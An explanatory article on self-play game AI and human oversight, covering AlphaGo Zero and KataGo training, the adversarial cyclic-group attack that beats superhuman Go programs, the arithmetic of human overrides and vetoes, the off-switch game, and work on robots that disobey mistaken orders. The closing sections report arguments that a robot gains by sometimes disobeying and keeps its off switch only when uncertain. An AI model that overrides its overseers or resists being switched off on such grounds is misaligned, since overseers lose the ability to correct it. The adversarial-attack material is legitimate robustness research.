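# Human Steering and Oversight of Self-Play AI Systems That Outplay Humans

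## How self-play training works and where people enter it

Self-play trains a computer program on games it plays against copies of itself. The rules determine who won each game, and a training procedure adjusts the program based on the result, without a person grading individual moves. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used self-play to build TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that the last version of TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series against a former world champion by a single point.

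Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used self-play to overtake the best human Go players. It then overtook the strongest chess engines, which had been ahead of people since around the time IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People still decide what a program practises, what counts as winning, and whether to play the move it recommends. Go and chess are good places to test whether any of these decisions help once the program is the stronger player, because every game ends in a result that anyone can count.

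In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, compared with roughly 35 legal moves and 80 moves in chess. No computer can examine every continuation in either game, so a program needs a way to pick out the few moves worth examining and to judge a position without playing it out.

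### One cycle of training

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, shows the training loop in its simplest form. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the system starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The part that produces p is called the policy network, and the part that produces v is called the value network. These names come from the first AlphaGo, which had two separate networks that AlphaGo Zero merged into one. The parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are useless until the network is trained.

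Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass through the tree starts at the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest total of Q + U. Q is the average value the search has found so far below that move. U is a bonus:

U = k × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

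P is the policy network's probability for the move, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has barely tried. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search shifts toward moves whose results have stayed good. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. In training, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. People who use Go programs describe the amount of search by the number of visits, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

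The search ends with a visit count for each move. Converted into probabilities π, these counts are nearly always a better guide to play than the network's initial probabilities p. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to the counts, which kept the games varied. After that, it chose the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

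Training then changes the parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. After enough rounds, a single evaluation by the network gives a result close to the one the search needed 1,600 passes to find. The next search starts from those better guesses and improves on them, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version also had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far before it could generate training data.

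All the training data in this loop comes from the program's own games. The result z records which of two nearly identical players won, but the other might have won under perfect play. If both copies misjudge a kind of position in the same way, or never reach it, nothing in the data corrects the error, and it can remain even in a program that beats the best human players.

### From human games to rules alone

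The first AlphaGo relied heavily on human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained its policy network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved the network by self-play and trained a value network on the resulting games. This program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a successor beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 the following March. The self-play version of the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated people, but the imitating version worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had narrowed the network towards a single best one.

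AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The two programs also differed in architecture, so the score does not isolate the effect of human examples. In a better controlled test from the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network only to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Imitation alone evidently limits how well a program can play. The test does not show whether starting from human games harms a program that then trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master, which began from human data and also used hand-built features, lost to a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

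Later in 2017 DeepMind generalised the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then the computer champion, after four hours of training, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. DeepMind kept almost all the settings the same across games but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

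KataGo, the open-source Go program on which much later research relies, is a partial exception to the trend toward less human input. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, also started from random play and used no human games, but built in some knowledge of Go. KataGo's network receives extra game-specific features as input, and it learns to predict who will own each point of the board and by how much the game will be won, as well as who will win. Wu argues that a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game, while a map of ownership shows where the network misjudged the position. With these and some more general improvements, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about one-fiftieth of the computation.

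### What people still decide

DeepMind described its later programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. According to Canaan and colleagues' summary of his critique, the programs are hybrids because people supplied the tree search and the rules, and the programs could have learned neither by themselves. The objection is fair, and much of the evidence for it is in the DeepMind papers, which each list the knowledge their program was given. The three best-documented runs differ a good deal in what their designers chose.

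| Choice | AlphaGo Zero, first run | AlphaZero, chess | KataGo, main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19×19 | 8×8 | 19×19, with some games on smaller boards |
| Size of network | 20 blocks of layers | 20 blocks | 6 blocks, enlarged in stages to 20 |
| Search passes per move | 1,600 | 800 | up to 1,000 on a quarter of turns, up to 200 on the rest |
| Games played | 4.9 million | 44 million | 4.2 million |
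| Length of run | 3 days | 9 hours | 19 days |

People first choose the rules and the win condition, even for an established game like Go. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring because the scoring that people use is not well defined until both sides have settled their boundaries. Its designers also ended any game that reached 722 moves. For chess, they had to decide what a draw is worth, so AlphaZero maximises its expected result, whereas AlphaGo Zero maximised its chance of winning.

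In the standard recipe, each game starts from the ordinary opening position, so the program practises only the positions its own play reaches from there. Designers can also start games from other positions, and several of the experiments on correcting strong programs depend on doing so.

Exploration noise helps the search try good moves that the network rates too low. Suppose the right move has a policy probability of 0.008%, as in a case the KataGo project documents from one of its older networks. After 1,600 visits to the position, the bonus U for that move, still untried, is 0.0032k. A favourite with a probability of 50% and 1,500 visits has a bonus of 0.0133k. If the two moves look equally good so far, the search visits the favourite again. AlphaGo Zero therefore replaced a quarter of the policy's probability at the current position with random noise, and AlphaZero and KataGo do the same.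 People choose how concentrated the noise is. DeepMind scaled the concentration to the usual number of legal moves in each game. KataGo's developers also directed half of the noise towards moves that the network rates low, but still well above the hopeless ones. They describe their formula for this as arbitrary, and they never confirmed the benefit in a controlled run.

The remaining choices are about resources. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network, while KataGo never used more than 28 graphics processors at once. About 17.5 days into KataGo's run, Wu cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, to a tenth of its previous value to get the most strength out of the final days. People also decide when to stop training. AlphaZero stopped after 700,000 training steps, though Silver and colleagues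 note that earlier DeepMind programs had trained for 100 times as long. A second AlphaGo Zero run, with a larger network and 40 days of training instead of three, produced a stronger player. Training usually ends when the budget runs out, so a finished program may not have learned all it could.

### How far ahead the programs are

Players of both games measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

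E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. Elo ratings also show how much of a program's strength comes from search. On DeepMind's internal scale, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search. Without search, playing only the network's first choice, it reached 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144.

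Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* puts Stockfish's chess rating at about 3,653, nearly 800 points above the highest rating Magnus Carlsen ever held. Carlsen, still the top-rated human, was rated 2,823 in August 2026, according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026). That is 830 points below Stockfish, and the Elo formula predicts that he would manage fewer than two draws in a hundred games.

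The rating gap is not as precise as it looks, because engines and people hardly ever play each other in rated games. In *Real engine ELO*, a forum thread opened by De Billoëz (2026), the engine tester John Kominek explains that separate rating lists are unconnected pools. Each list ranks its own members reliably, but a rating from one means little in another. Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on a fast-play list and 3,600 on a slower one. Its successor, Stockfish 18, is rated 4,093 and 3,829 on two lists for chess with unusual starting positions in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). Ratings may also have a ceiling. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that perfect chess is probably a draw, so no player could gain points by winning beyond a rating of about 4,000. Even if 200 points are taken off the gap to correct for these problems,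 the engine's expected score against a human is still about 0.97.

### Kinds of intervention

*Steering* means any deliberate change to what a system practises, aims at or is allowed to do. It changes the system itself, so its effects carry over into every later game. Wu steered KataGo by mixing smaller boards into its training, and the resulting network plays at a superhuman level on every size from 9×9 to 19×19. It also appears to play well on boards larger than 30×30, which were not part of its training.

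In an *override*, a person replaces one of the system's decisions with their own. For example, a chess player might make a pawn move when an engine recommends trading rooks. This improves on the engine's choice only if the player's move is better. A *veto* demands less, because the person only blocks the system's choice and lets a default take over. Game programs often resign when their estimated chance of winning drops low enough, and an operator can veto the resignation so that the game continues. DeepMind did something similar when training AlphaGo Zero, turning off resignation in 10% of games to count how often the program would have given up a game it could have won.

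The last two terms describe ongoing arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. For example, a correspondence chess player may let an engine suggest moves but check each one before sending it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a Go program plays strangers on a server and its operator can disconnect it. Speed often determines which arrangement is possible. A correspondence player may have days for each move, but AlphaGo Zero made a training move about every 0.4 seconds across millions of games, which is too fast for anyone to approve each one.

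## What it means to call a system superhuman

Researchers usually call a game program superhuman once it has beaten the best human players they could find. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a typical case, Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, a variant where players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Obscuro completed 100 games against people on chess.com, then played 20 more against the site's top-ranked player of the variant. The researchers concluded from the results that Obscuro is superhuman.

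Calling a program superhuman can mean three different things. It can mean that the program scores better than the best humans over the opponents and positions it normally meets. It can mean that the program judges every kind of position at least as well as a good human would. Or it can mean that nobody can beat the program regularly, even after studying it for weaknesses. A match against people who play normally is good evidence of the program's average strength, but very little evidence of how it performs in every kind of position or against a prepared opponent.

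These claims can be far apart. Suppose a program scores 0.99 against the best humans, a lead of about 800 Elo points, but loses every game in which one rare pattern appears. If the pattern appears by chance in one game in a thousand, the program's expected score drops to 0.989 and its lead shrinks by about 17 points. Nobody would notice, since rating lists differ from each other by more than that. But an opponent who can produce the pattern in nine games out of ten would hold the same program to a score of about 0.1.

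A system's average-case strength is how well it does in the situations it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is how well it does in those that suit it least. Game theorists measure the worst case by *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against the system than against perfect play. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, but the results of any opponent that regularly beats a program give a minimum for that program's exploitability.

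There were reasons to expect strong Go programs to be hard to exploit. An idealised version of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a program should encounter any easy trick during training and learn to avoid it. Some researchers had also argued that games like Go become more *transitive* as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C.

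### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They built an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, and announced their first results in November 2022.

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, using a neural network, a tree search and the results of its games. But it played all its games against fixed copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. In self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own policy network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy network instead. The team therefore had to be able to query KataGo's network on any position,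 as anyone who downloads the program can, but they did not need access to the network's parameters.

The adversary's network started out random and would have learned little from losing to KataGo at full strength, so the team first trained it against an early KataGo network that did no searching. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, the team switched to a later network. Once the adversary could beat the latest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary trained on about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo, and used 14% as much computation.

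The first weakness this method found involved passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo nothing for territory that still had enemy stones in it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and KataGo had won. Still, KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to play by. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it wouldn't pass while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched version, so the researchers trained a new adversary.

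### The cyclic attack

The new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates captures. In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty captures the whole group. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent can never fill both. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with fewer usually dies.

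A *cyclic group* is a group of stones that forms a closed loop, usually with enemy stones inside. *Game analysis*, a commentary that Wang's team published alongside the paper, follows a typical game. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. Around move 20 the adversary built a small square of stones that any experienced player would consider dead. KataGo's stones encircled the square, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded those stones. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved its loop with a simple move that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, lost the group, and lost the game by 83.5 points.

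In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings sharply before then. In one game it fell from 91% to below 1% between two of KataGo's turns, rose back above 99%, then fell and recovered once more before the adversary captured the group.

The search method helps explain why the warning comes so late. The value network rates the loop as safe, and the search mostly averages the value network's ratings of future positions. The search exposes the mistake only when a line of moves in its tree reaches the capture and the rules remove the stones. If the capture is many moves ahead and the policy network gives those moves low probabilities, the search rarely gets that far.

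Wang and colleagues gave the adversary 600 visits per move and varied KataGo's search. These are the results against KataGo without the passing patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The patched version did slightly better at 4,096 visits, winning 4.3% of its games instead of 2.7%. A January 2023 draft by Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of just over 77% against KataGo with search, so the attack improved considerably before publication. Two perfect players who swap colours would each score 0.5 on average, so the attack's 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at roughly 0.47 or more, out of a maximum of 0.5.

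The team estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best humans at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put its rating around 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. The estimates rest on a chain of comparisons that begins with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and they assume that ratings are transitive. The adversary's results break that assumption, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but it is hard to doubt that KataGo with enough search is stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its 50 games against the adversary. With that few games, its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

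More search helps. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, identified the last position in each of ten lost games from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. However, the adversary adapted when it trained against deeper search. In a sample of its wins, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, up from 6.4 in games against shallower search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

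Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other self-play programs that even the best humans almost never beat. It won these games even though its search was predicting KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves its opponents made.

### An amateur beats the programs

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, since the adversary also does badly against some older KataGo networks. Either way, transitivity fails here,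 because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary.

In an early form of the attack, as the adversary got better at beating strong KataGo networks, it began to lose more often to a much weaker one from early in KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues think the weak network also failed to detect the trap, but played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

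The adversary's play follows a recognisable plan, so a person can copy it. Pelrine, whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. The player first places a small group where the program will surround it, then loosely surrounds the program's encircling stones and fills their liberties before the program defends. Meanwhile, the player must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the small group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the encircling stones by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

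*Human games*, the team's collection of game records, gives Pelrine's scores. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available to play on KGS. The attack also worked in the fifteenth game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, or nine free moves at the start. A professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine won six of nine games at 4,096 visits and also won at 100,000. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

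### The argument over the word

In February 2023 a Go player argued in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that if a strong amateur can repeatedly beat the best programs without help during the game, people should stop describing Go as a game that AI has mastered. The post's first title made the stronger claim that Go was now "unsolved". The player changed it after readers pointed out that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go on a full-sized board.

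The more substantial objection was about who had really beaten KataGo. Pelrine played the moves, but a program trained at great expense against KataGo had found the method. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers. Someone who beat Magnus Carlsen with a surprise an engine had found would still have beaten him, because the score of a match does not depend on where a player's knowledge came from. One commenter answered that this comparison leaves out how the adversary trained. If somebody beat Carlsen with a trick found by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times, it would be much less clear who deserved the credit.

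The simulation example also shows why it is reasonable to use "superhuman" for ordinary strength. Nobody requires a human champion to beat every opponent who has practised on a frozen copy of them. Champions can also change their play after a loss, while the KataGo networks in these games stayed fixed. People who call Carlsen the strongest player in the world mean that he has the best results against the opponents he meets, and KataGo far exceeds every human by that standard. One commenter on the post called KataGo "strongly superhuman unless exploited".

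In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), David Wu, KataGo's developer, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who helped lead the attack, says his team now uses a similar phrase, "typically superhuman". The post is right that worst-case strength is what matters to anyone relying on such a program against an opponent who wants it to fail. But it wrongly treats worst-case strength as the only kind "superhuman" can describe. Most users of Go programs want help analyzing ordinary positions, and the programs are excellent at that.

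### Why self-play missed it

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on the same post. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means that in each layer every point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suspects it learned a rule something like this, where m(i→j) is the count that stone i passes to its neighbour j:

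m(i→j) = liberties next to i + the counts that i received from all its other neighbours

Suppose no two stones share a liberty. If the group has branches but no loop, each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one path, so the total is right. If the group forms a ring, the counts keep going round. In a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, the counts moving clockwise have gone round twice after 40 steps and add up to 12, as do those moving counterclockwise. Adding the two totals at a stone gives 24 liberties instead of 6, which makes the group look safe. The network's real calculation is surely messier, but the example shows how a rule that looks sound can fail only on loops.

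A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares the failure to do this to a common programming mistake, where code that explores a network of connections works on branching structures but fails on loops because it doesn't record where it has been. The correct method uses more of the neural network's capacity, and the network gains little in training from learning it. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in question arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

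The post questioned whether miscounting fully explained the failure, since KataGo handles simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this points to the loop as the cause, and that in many positions the misjudgement disappears when the board is edited to break the loop without changing the rest of the fight. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in several test positions when they broke a loop by recolouring or moving one or two stones. The best move stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Inside the network, the difference appeared mainly in a few channels of one late layer. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on such positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged the cyclic groups.

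This is good evidence that loops cause the error, but weaker evidence for the counting rule, which nobody has identified in the network. Wu gave the account a more than 70% chance of being broadly right. Gleave's team later built a Go program on a different kind of network, and an adversary beat that one too, which is evidence against blaming convolution alone.

The scarcity of examples probably matters more. Fights between surrounded groups vary enormously, depending on how many liberties each side has, whether either has an eye, and what else is nearby. Self-play covers the ordinary ones well enough for KataGo to play them better than any human. Wu thinks too little of this skill carries over when one of the groups forms a loop, so the network would have to learn cyclic fights largely from cyclic examples, which rarely come up in self-play. The weakness has been hard to patch for the same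 reason. KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues still beat the retrained program with new cyclic attacks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

### What the weaker player knew

So a much weaker player can know something elementary that a superhuman system has not learned. Anyone who can count liberties can see that a surrounded loop is in danger, because people learn to count them as a general rule that works for a group of any shape.

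It was much harder to know that KataGo would get this wrong. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to study their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the cyclic weakness before their adversary did. Go players already knew of other flaws in such programs, including trouble with *ladders*, long chases that run diagonally across the board, and with a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. Developers had created countermeasures for those flaws. Finding the cyclic weakness took a machine search of about a million games, and Pelrine could learn to use it in play only after that search.

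Before November 2022, a player who disagreed with KataGo about a cyclic group would have had no good way to tell that KataGo was wrong. The program would have shown a 99% chance of winning, and it would have been right in nearly every other disagreement with that player.

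## When a weaker reviewer improves a stronger system

A Go player can improve KataGo's results by intervening if enough of the moves the player doubts are real mistakes. The share required depends on how often KataGo errs and on whether the player replaces the move or only vetoes it.

### Overrides

Suppose that every case has exactly one right answer. Let p be the share of a reviewer's overrides that fall on real errors, and let q be the chance that the replacement is right when the system was wrong. Overriding an error gains a right answer with probability q, while overriding a correct answer always loses one. The total rises only if pq is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

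p > 1 / (1 + q)

A reviewer who always knows the right answer (q = 1) improves the system only if more than half of their overrides fall on errors. A reviewer who finds the right answer only half the time (q = 0.5) needs more than two-thirds of their overrides to fall on errors.

Suppose a system is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and a human reviewer overrides 50 of its decisions. Ten of those decisions are errors, and the reviewer fixes 8 of them. The other 40 are correct until the reviewer changes them, so the number of correct decisions falls to 980 + 8 − 40 = 948. The reviewer has some ability to spot errors. They override half of the system's 20 errors and only 4% of its correct decisions, so they are about 12 times as likely to override an error. But correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so most of the overrides still change correct decisions.

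With q = 0.8, p must exceed 0.56, which means the odds that an objection falls on an error must exceed 1/q, or 1.25. Those odds equal the odds of an error before any review, here 20 to 980, multiplied by how much likelier the reviewer is to object to an error than to a correct choice. The reviewer must therefore be about 61 times likelier to object to an error. If the system improves to 998 right answers in 1,000, the reviewer must be about 624 times likelier. Each tenfold drop in the system's error rate requires a reviewer roughly ten times as selective.

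Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions, where q is always 1 because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. They studied *complementarity*, which means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always matches their answer when they agree. Then the pair achieves complementarity exactly when more than half of the overrides correct AI errors. The AI was more accurate in four of the seven clinical data sets they examined, and in all four, at most half of the clinicians' overrides corrected AI errors.

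Counting right answers treats every mistake as equally costly. If fixing an error gains G on average and spoiling a correct choice loses L, the condition becomes

p × q × G > (1 − p) × L

Suppose each error the reviewer fixed in the example gained ten points and each answer the reviewer spoiled lost one. The 50 overrides would then gain 80 points and lose 40, so the reviewer would be worth having despite lowering the count to 948. Go and chess positions often have several good moves, so replacing one with another may lose very little, whereas failing to rescue a large group of stones can lose the game. But in a position where only one move avoids defeat, a single bad override undoes all of the program's earlier good play.

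A general feeling that a move looks odd is unlikely to be hundreds of times more common on errors than on good moves, especially when the program often plays moves that people find strange. A warning sign based on a known weakness might be that much more common on errors. For example, a player who overrides KataGo only when it neglects a surrounded loop of its own stones will hardly ever interfere in an ordinary game, because such loops are so rare. When the rule does apply, KataGo is much more likely than usual to be wrong, and the player needs only modest skill to find a saving move.

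### Vetoes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of a veto. A robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human is considering an action worth U to that human, but it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Without review, the robot can only compare the average value of acting, E[U], with the value of doing nothing, which is 0. Its expected value is therefore max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over the robot's probabilities for U. A perfect judge allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring to that judge is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value without review, and it is greater whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values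 of U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a robot would leave its off switch working. Its incentive to do so is the difference between the two quantities, and that incentive disappears if the robot is certain what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when humans reason imperfectly, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about their preferences. The same difference measures how much a veto is worth to whoever runs the system.

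Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. The possible gain contributes 9 to the average and the possible loss takes away 5, so acting without review is worth 4. A perfect reviewer blocks all the losses and raises the value to 9. Now let the reviewer err at rate e in both directions, blocking that share of good actions and passing that share of bad ones. Review is then worth

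9(1 − e) − 5e = 9 − 14e

This exceeds 4 if e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. A reviewer who is wrong a third of the time would improve the results. Changing the loss changes the answer a good deal:

| The action | Best result without review | With a perfect reviewer | Review helps if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10 (90%) or loses 50 (10%) | 4, by acting | 9 | 0.36 |
| Gains 10 (99%) or loses 50 (1%) | 9.4, by acting | 9.9 | 0.05 |
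| Gains 10 (99%) or loses 5,000 (1%) | 0, by not acting | 9.9 | 0.17 |

If A is the average contribution of the gains and B that of the losses, the limit on e is the smaller of A and B, divided by their sum. The limit is highest, at one half, when A and B are equal and acting is no better than not acting. Making the system safer lowers the limit, because there are fewer losses to prevent and just as many good actions to block by mistake. With a potential loss of 5,000, acting without review no longer makes sense. The alternative to review is then not to act at all, and a fairly unreliable reviewer can be useful again.

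The two kinds of reviewer error also matter differently in these cases. When the loss is 50 and has a probability of 1%, a reviewer who catches every bad action still does net harm if they block more than about 5% of the good ones. When the loss is 5,000, a reviewer who blocks half of the good actions is still worthwhile if they let through fewer than about 10% of the bad ones.

Real reviewers probably don't err at a constant rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and who lets an action through with probability

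1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A reviewer with a β of 0 judges perfectly, and one with a larger β judges more erratically. With β = 10, the reviewer approves an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one that loses 50 less than 1% of the time. This reviewer raises the value from 4 to about 6.5 in the first row of the table, but lowers it from 9.4 to about 7.2 in the second, almost entirely by blocking good actions.

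The formula assumes that people notice the largest mistakes most easily. That may not hold when the system is stronger than its reviewer, because its worst mistakes could be the ones a weaker player cannot follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Something may well go wrong with the driving, but the toddler would not understand what, so giving them an off switch would be irresponsible.

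A reviewer's knowledge can matter more than their reasoning ability. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. A rational AI in this version always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. Yet telling the human more, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to defer. In Go and chess both sides see the whole board, so a human reviewer has no private information about the position and has to rely on judgement.

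Games also lack a harmless default. A chess player must move, and passing in Go usually wastes a turn. But a reviewer who vetoes an engine's move can fall back on the engine's second choice. If the engine rates the two moves almost equally, a mistaken veto does little harm, so the reviewer can be wrong more often and still improve play overall.

### What obedience costs

An override or a veto takes effect only if the system accepts it. A system that always complies gives people the most control, but it also carries out their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much worse this makes the results. In its model, a person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong action, and the robot has to learn about the person's preferences from the orders.

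Each action has measurable features, such as the speed and comfort of a car journey, and the person's preferences are a set of weights on those features. One robot carries out every order. A second robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that looks best on that estimate. The second robot can outperform the person because occasional mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. Milli and colleagues proved that if the second robot's model of the person is right and it weighs the evidence correctly, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the person sometimes gives wrong orders.

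This extra reward is called the robot's *autonomy advantage*. To earn any of it, the robot must sometimes disobey, and in the long run it follows an order only if the order was the best one. People who make more mistakes eventually have more to gain from such a robot, but they have to wait longer for the benefit because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

All this depends on the robot having the right list of features. Suppose a robot believes that only two features matter, and it can choose among actions that score −1, 0 or +1 on both. The middle action is never the single best one, whatever weights the features have. If the person orders it, the robot will conclude that the person made a mistake, when they may care about something missing from the list. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that lacked some of the relevant features could do worse than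 robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features still did better than blindly obedient ones, though they were more obedient than they needed to be.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first several orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to obey. A robot with a sound model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would often have refused, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features, and robots with complete lists did as well as before.

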